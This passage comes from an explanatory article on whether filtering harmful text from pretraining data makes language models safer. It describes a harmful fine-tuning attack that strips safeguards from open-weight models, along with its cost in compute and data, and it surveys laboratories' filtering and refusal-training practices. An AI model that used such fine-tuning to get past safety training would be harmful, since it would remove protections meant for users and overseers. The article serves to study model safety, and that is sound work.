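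Ten thousand steps is also a modest barrier. The attack took about 17 hours on two data-center processors, and someone who can run it that long can probably run it longer. The researchers think good training material would be harder to obtain than computing power. The documents and test questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, even though the content was fairly harmless.

The researchers also tested the filtered models from Maini and colleagues' project, which didn't consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. This fits the distinction in *Deep Ignorance* between harmful tendencies and precise knowledge. A model can produce an insult from ordinary words and a general idea of how people argue, but it can't work out the details of a laboratory procedure that way. The distinction remains a hypothesis, because no experiment has filtered toxic text and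 hazardous facts from the same data and compared the results.

### What developers do now

The case for adding toxic text doesn't appear to have changed common practice. In early 2026, Rathi and Radford wrote that most leading laboratories use basic data filtering as part of their safety work. Their filtering methods are harder to establish. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and datasets and identified eight strategies for removing harmful text. *Deep Ignorance* notes that several major developers have mentioned filtering harmful material from pretraining data, but that none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

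Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, nearly a thousand times as many as the largest run with 4chan data. The company removed not-safe-for-work material and sensitive personal information, but left filtering for specific kinds of harm until future models. The report doesn't compare Beam with an unfiltered version, so it doesn't show whether the filtering made Beam safer.

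Beam's later training still includes harmful text. Reflection AI fine-tuned a separate safety model on harmful requests, attempts to get around its rules, and harmless requests that look dangerous. It then transferred what that model had learned to Beam. Some of the training conversations contain harmful content in their earlier turns, but the loss covers only the final turn, in which the model refuses to continue.
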